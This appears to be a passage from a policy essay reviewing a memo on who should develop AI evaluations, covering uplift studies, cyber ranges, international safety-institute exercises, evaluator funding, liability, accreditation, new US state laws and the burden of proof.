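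AI companies have also run uplift studies. Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic tested whether its own models helped novices plan to acquire bioweapons. The models helped noticeably, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A company can therefore act on an unwelcome result from its own test, but one example doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because outsiders rarely hear about the tests a company chose not to develop. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

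### Cyber ranges and black-box tests

The memo's cyber case covers black-box adversarial tests, in which testers try to get a model to help with misuse. The UK institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its December 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra includes one.

A cyber range tests what a model can do when it acts largely by itself, whereas an adversarial test may mainly test whether the model's safeguards hold. Neither necessarily requires access to the model's inner workings, so they look similar on the access criterion. They differ more on cost and skill. A small team can write adversarial prompts, but building a realistic network takes much more engineering, and its developers have to make sure that a model can't succeed through an unintended shortcut. The network's complexity also makes a range harder for outsiders to verify, because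 they may need to attack it themselves to find its flaws, whereas they can read a list of prompts in a day.

For these reasons, the recommendation to fund third parties for black-box cyber tests doesn't automatically extend to ranges. An AISI with enough engineers might do better to build a range itself or with a contractor, especially if it wants to keep the design secret from the companies whose models it tests. Thurnherr and colleagues were right to sort combinations of a risk and a method, because "cyber misuse" alone would be too broad to assign to anyone. The combinations will need regular updates. Early on, UK AISI called model evaluation a new and rapidly evolving science and said it routinely revised its approach.

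### What companies and outsiders each report

Anka Reuel, who also co-wrote the memo, has studied how developers and third parties divide the work of evaluating social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough information to understand the result in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations 2.64.

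The size of this gap is probably misleading. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so these papers were likely to discuss the topic in detail. But they scored developers' release reports on all seven topics, including those a report never mentioned. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test can score well if it is described at length. The study doesn't cover biosecurity, so it provides little evidence about who should develop the tests in the memo's appendix.

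Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias, but they depend on disclosure to learn how much electricity its training used or how a company treated the workers who labelled its data. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' release reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation, and third parties could do little to fill the gap. For questions like these, the first step of the memo's procedure leaves only the company to do the evaluation, however serious its conflict of interest. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often happen only when they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. This supports the memo's suggestion to mandate evaluations that no one else can do.

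### Specialisation among governments

The memo suggests that AISIs in countries with leading AI companies could serve the others. The international network of institutes held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 that are the closest thing to a test of this idea. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in them.

In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK had leading roles in every exercise, and the United States and Japan in one each. Australia ran its own tests in two, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them.

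Some specialisation has happened, but it doesn't follow the pattern in the memo. Singapore led the most exercises, jointly with the UK, although the leading AI companies are mostly elsewhere. One likely reason is that the exercises didn't always need special access. Anybody could download the models used in the November 2024 pilot and the multilingual tests of February 2025. These exercises can't show whether an institute with privileged access to a company's unreleased model would share its tests or results with the others.

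They do show that one institute can write a test and another can run it. In the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, the lead institute ran Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks on its own platform. But the three other institutes that helped design the exercise without leading it all ran models themselves. Adan and colleagues caution that the records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative, and that a report may leave out some of what an institute did.

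Under the memo's proposal, Canada and Singapore both save money if Canada chooses to translate and analyse tests while Singapore runs them. But an institute that can't run a test itself has to trust another government's scoring and can't repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would cost more than full specialisation, but it would let each institute check the tests that others develop for it.

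## The proposed market for evaluations and the response to the paper

A government can only choose the best developer for a test if it has several to choose from. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want governments to help build a market of independent evaluation developers and, in the long run, mainly oversee it. They argue that competition could improve evaluations. They also worry about relying on AISIs alone, because public spending is falling in some countries. If an AISI did most of the work and then lost its budget, much of that work could stop, while developers with other funding could continue theirs.

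The budget argument is sound, but the argument from competition depends on who the customer is. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. Similarly, a chatbot company that could choose among five mycological societies to test its product could pick the most lenient one. More test developers will improve quality only if someone other than the tested company chooses among them, or if outsiders can recognise a bad test.

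The market is still very small. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) counted only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as the UK and US institutes, as of January 2026. Most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users, and assessments rarely last more than a few weeks. The count covers outside assessment of leading models, so it probably understates how many people can write a test. Academics publish many evaluations without seeing an unreleased model.

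### Tools, standards and reporting

Thurnherr and colleagues propose twelve measures for building the market. One would require AI companies to develop certain evaluations themselves, as in the biology and cyber cases. Most of the others would make it cheaper to enter the field or easier to tell good work from bad.

Governments could publish more tools like Inspect, the UK institute's software for building and running evaluations. With Inspect, the mycological society wouldn't have to write its own program to send 200 photographs to a chatbot and record the answers. Governments could also give academics grants and computing power, and support technology that lets outsiders work with a model without exposing the company's secrets.

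That technology exists, but only on a small scale. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial that combined PySyft software with secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer. The tester couldn't see the model, and the model's owner couldn't see the test. The trial used a small language model, and the method would have to become much more efficient to work on leading models.

A more ambitious tool would check whether an evaluation works. Thurnherr and colleagues don't describe one, but a government could, for example, run the mushroom test on a chatbot deliberately trained to call death caps edible and see whether its score fell. They hope such tools would let companies develop more evaluations themselves with minimal conflicts of interest. This seems optimistic. The check would catch a test that ignored death caps, but a company could still pass it with a test that left out another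 deadly species.

Governments could also support standards by bringing evaluation developers together to work out best practices, and by setting a common format for documenting how a test was built and run. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that newcomers gain little from such meetings if only established organisations attend, but that the quality of discussion would suffer if anyone could. Since standards take a long time to write, governments could meanwhile publish guidelines on which evaluations they want, and announce that some may become compulsory. A university team would then have more reason to expect that someone will use its work. But if governments are overconfident in their guidelines, they could steer everyone towards the same tests and discourage experiments.

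In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, also published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, the conditions require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and don't allow their pay to depend on the results. The conditions mostly cover running evaluations.

The proposal for mandatory reporting deals more directly with developing evaluations. Companies would have to report on the evaluations they develop, publishing a redacted version and giving officials a fuller one. They might also have to register some internal evaluations in advance. Registration would expose a mushroom test that a company announced and then dropped because its chatbot did badly. If nobody at the company had proposed the test, registration alone wouldn't reveal the gap, but officials could find it by comparing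 the register with their own guidelines.

Brundage and colleagues found that companies' voluntary release reports often omit the methods of outside tests. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors, so others cannot ask them about their methods.

### Liability, accreditation and the new state laws

A small evaluation developer may not know what it would owe if its test were wrong. Suppose the mycological society's test misses a poisonous species, the food-safety agency relies on the test, and a forager dies. If the law is unclear, the society might avoid the field or feel pressure to accept an exploitative contract. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments publish clear guidance, and that AISIs consider taking on third parties' liability in the short term.

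Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check, because auditors have much less money than AI companies. They propose a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, designed so that someone is still liable for any harm. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would go further. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Taxpayers pay for a careless test if an AISI takes on the liability, but under broad immunity the victim may bear the cost unless the AI company is liable.

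Accreditation is official recognition that an organisation is competent to do evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to publish clear steps for obtaining it, which could include a review of an organisation's internal governance. They present accreditation as an endorsement, so a government could recognise good developers without excluding others.

California has since adopted a similar idea in SB 813, enacted in September 2026. The law lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but AI companies don't have to use them. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found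 that the law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. Connecticut's pilot programme gives companies an incentive to seek verification by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

California's and Illinois's laws mainly cover who may conduct evaluations or audits. California's comes closer to the memo's subject because it requires an organisation to document its methods, but it doesn't settle who should develop the tests. The resemblance isn't evidence that legislators in either state had read the memo.

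### Brokering, and who should pay

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that AISIs or other public bodies act as brokers between third parties and AI companies for risks that mostly fall on outsiders. An AISI could negotiate model access for a third party. It would also see the contracts, which would help it judge whether anyone was testing for the right risks. Thurnherr and colleagues expect this to make third parties less dependent on company money.

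It isn't obvious how brokering would reduce financial dependence. If the food-safety agency obtains an unreleased version of the chatbot for the mycological society, the society no longer needs the company's goodwill to get access, which is a gain. But if the company still chooses the society and pays its fee, the society still has a reason to be lenient. The agency would also have to choose the society or control the money, and Thurnherr and colleagues don't specify that it should.

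Having more evaluators wouldn't solve this problem, because they would have so few customers. Brundage and colleagues explain that in other industries, the usual warning sign is a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its money from AI companies would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues name seven developers with safety policies as examples, so the evaluator would have to work for all seven.

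Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies be legally required to pay fees into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign them to companies and pay them. A company could object if its evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't seek out a more lenient one. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more failures.

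This is close to the system in the Gujarat experiment, which therefore supports a common fund better than brokering alone. In the United States, public companies similarly pay fees to finance the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees to finance the review of their clinical trials. A trust that a company funds voluntarily is a weaker arrangement. Meta initially gave $130 million over six years to a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to add money.

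Most of the fund would pay for conducting evaluations, but one of its five accounts would provide grants for reusable methods, training and new organisations. That account comes closest to the memo's subject. It could pay the mycological society to write a single test for all mushroom chatbots, so the society wouldn't depend on any one company.

The plan needs several institutions that don't yet exist, including the administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also cite concerns that evaluators and AI company staff share social networks and hold similar views about which risks matter, and a fund wouldn't change this. Some of the people who proposed the plan work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from compulsory fees.

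AI companies have begun to offer evaluators more access without a public broker. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators who would have "employee-like" privileges and could examine models before release. The AI Evaluator Forum set out conditions for embedded evaluators the same month, and METR gained employee-like access at Anthropic in October. But Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence in doubt. They also consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

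Embedded evaluators mainly conduct evaluations, though their access could also help people tune prompts to an unreleased model. The financial problem remains. In January, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors. In November, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that leading AI companies choose and pay for their own evaluations.

### The next two to four years

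Thurnherr and colleagues propose different roles for governments in the first two to four years, roughly until 2027 to 2029, and afterwards. At first, a government might cover some of the cost of entering the field, for example by funding specific projects through fast grants or by taking on liability. Once the market is more active, the government could concentrate on overseeing the main organisations and encouraging good work.

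"Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?" says that early support for the market may be unsustainable or undesirable in the long run. One likely problem is that evaluation developers who depended on government grants could lose their income in the same budget cuts as the AISI. The market would then do little to keep evaluation work going through such cuts, as it was meant to do.

The state laws make the early phase more urgent. Illinois's audits start in 2028. California's verification organisations must be designated by the same year, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. If only a few teams are capable by then, companies may have to wait for them or settle for worse ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than the field can supply encourages people to cut corners. They recommend public reports on the field's capacity at least quarterly, and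 extra training for academics, who already have many of the necessary skills.

Auditors will also need good tests. Some take as long to prepare and run as Active Site's uplift trial, so a government that starts funding this work in 2028 will be late.

It is harder to say when the early support should end, because Thurnherr and colleagues don't say what counts as an established market. The number of organisations could be misleading, since twenty developers with the same funder would all be in trouble if that funder withdrew. A better sign that the market is established would be that most of the work could continue without its largest funder.

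### Citations, agreement and influence

The memo has received limited direct response. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) propose a common way to describe evaluations, including the task, the model's settings, the prompts and the scoring. They cite Thurnherr on the need to standardise concepts, methods and reports, and for the point that outsiders' ability to scrutinise a third party's evaluation depends partly on how well its development was documented. The citation gives only Thurnherr's name and the year 2024, which doesn't quite match the memo, but it probably refers to the memo because both points appear there.

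Carro and colleagues agree with the memo on these two supporting points, but their framework doesn't rely on the memo's procedure for choosing developers or its plan for a market. The framework could be a starting point for the documentation standard the memo recommends. But it excludes studies that measure how AI assistance affects people, so it wouldn't cover the memo's human-uplift case.

Brundage and colleagues agree with much more of the memo. They also want accreditation, legal protection for evaluators, a large and varied pool of organisations, and less financial dependence on AI companies. None of their 330 references is to the memo, but Trager, Reuel and Lorenzo Pacchiardi co-wrote both works, so the agreement isn't independent support. Those three may have carried ideas from one to the other, or both works may have drawn on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2023 proposal for "regulatory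 markets", which both cite. In these markets, governments set acceptable levels of risk and private organisations find efficient ways to meet them.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Thurnherr and colleagues, by contrast, would have AISIs develop the most sensitive tests in-house.

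There is no known published rebuttal of the memo, and no government is known to have officially adopted its framework. The lack of criticism is weak evidence of agreement, because few people seem to have discussed the memo in print.

### The burden of proof

A broader objection, made to evaluation regimes in general and not in response to this memo, is that they make the public prove a model is dangerous when the company should have to prove it is safe. If nobody has written a good mushroom test, or the company withholds the access that a good test requires, the chatbot goes on sale anyway. A larger market of evaluation developers would probably find more dangers, but the burden of proof would still fall on the public.

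The limits of testing strengthen this objection. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A good result therefore can't prove that a model is safe. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An inconclusive test would then have the same effect as a reassuring one.

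The best reply is that the rule is at fault, and that a different rule could use the same tests to put the burden on the company. New drugs in the United States, for example, need approval before they go on sale. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. This would help, though they don't offer it as an answer to this objection. Such a finding wouldn't stop a release by itself, because they leave release decisions to regulators and courts. A law would have to forbid releasing a model until the evidence was sufficient.

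That law would also make the chatbot company want somebody to write a mushroom test quickly, since it couldn't sell the chatbot without one. The company would want the test to be easy, so it would matter even more who developed it.
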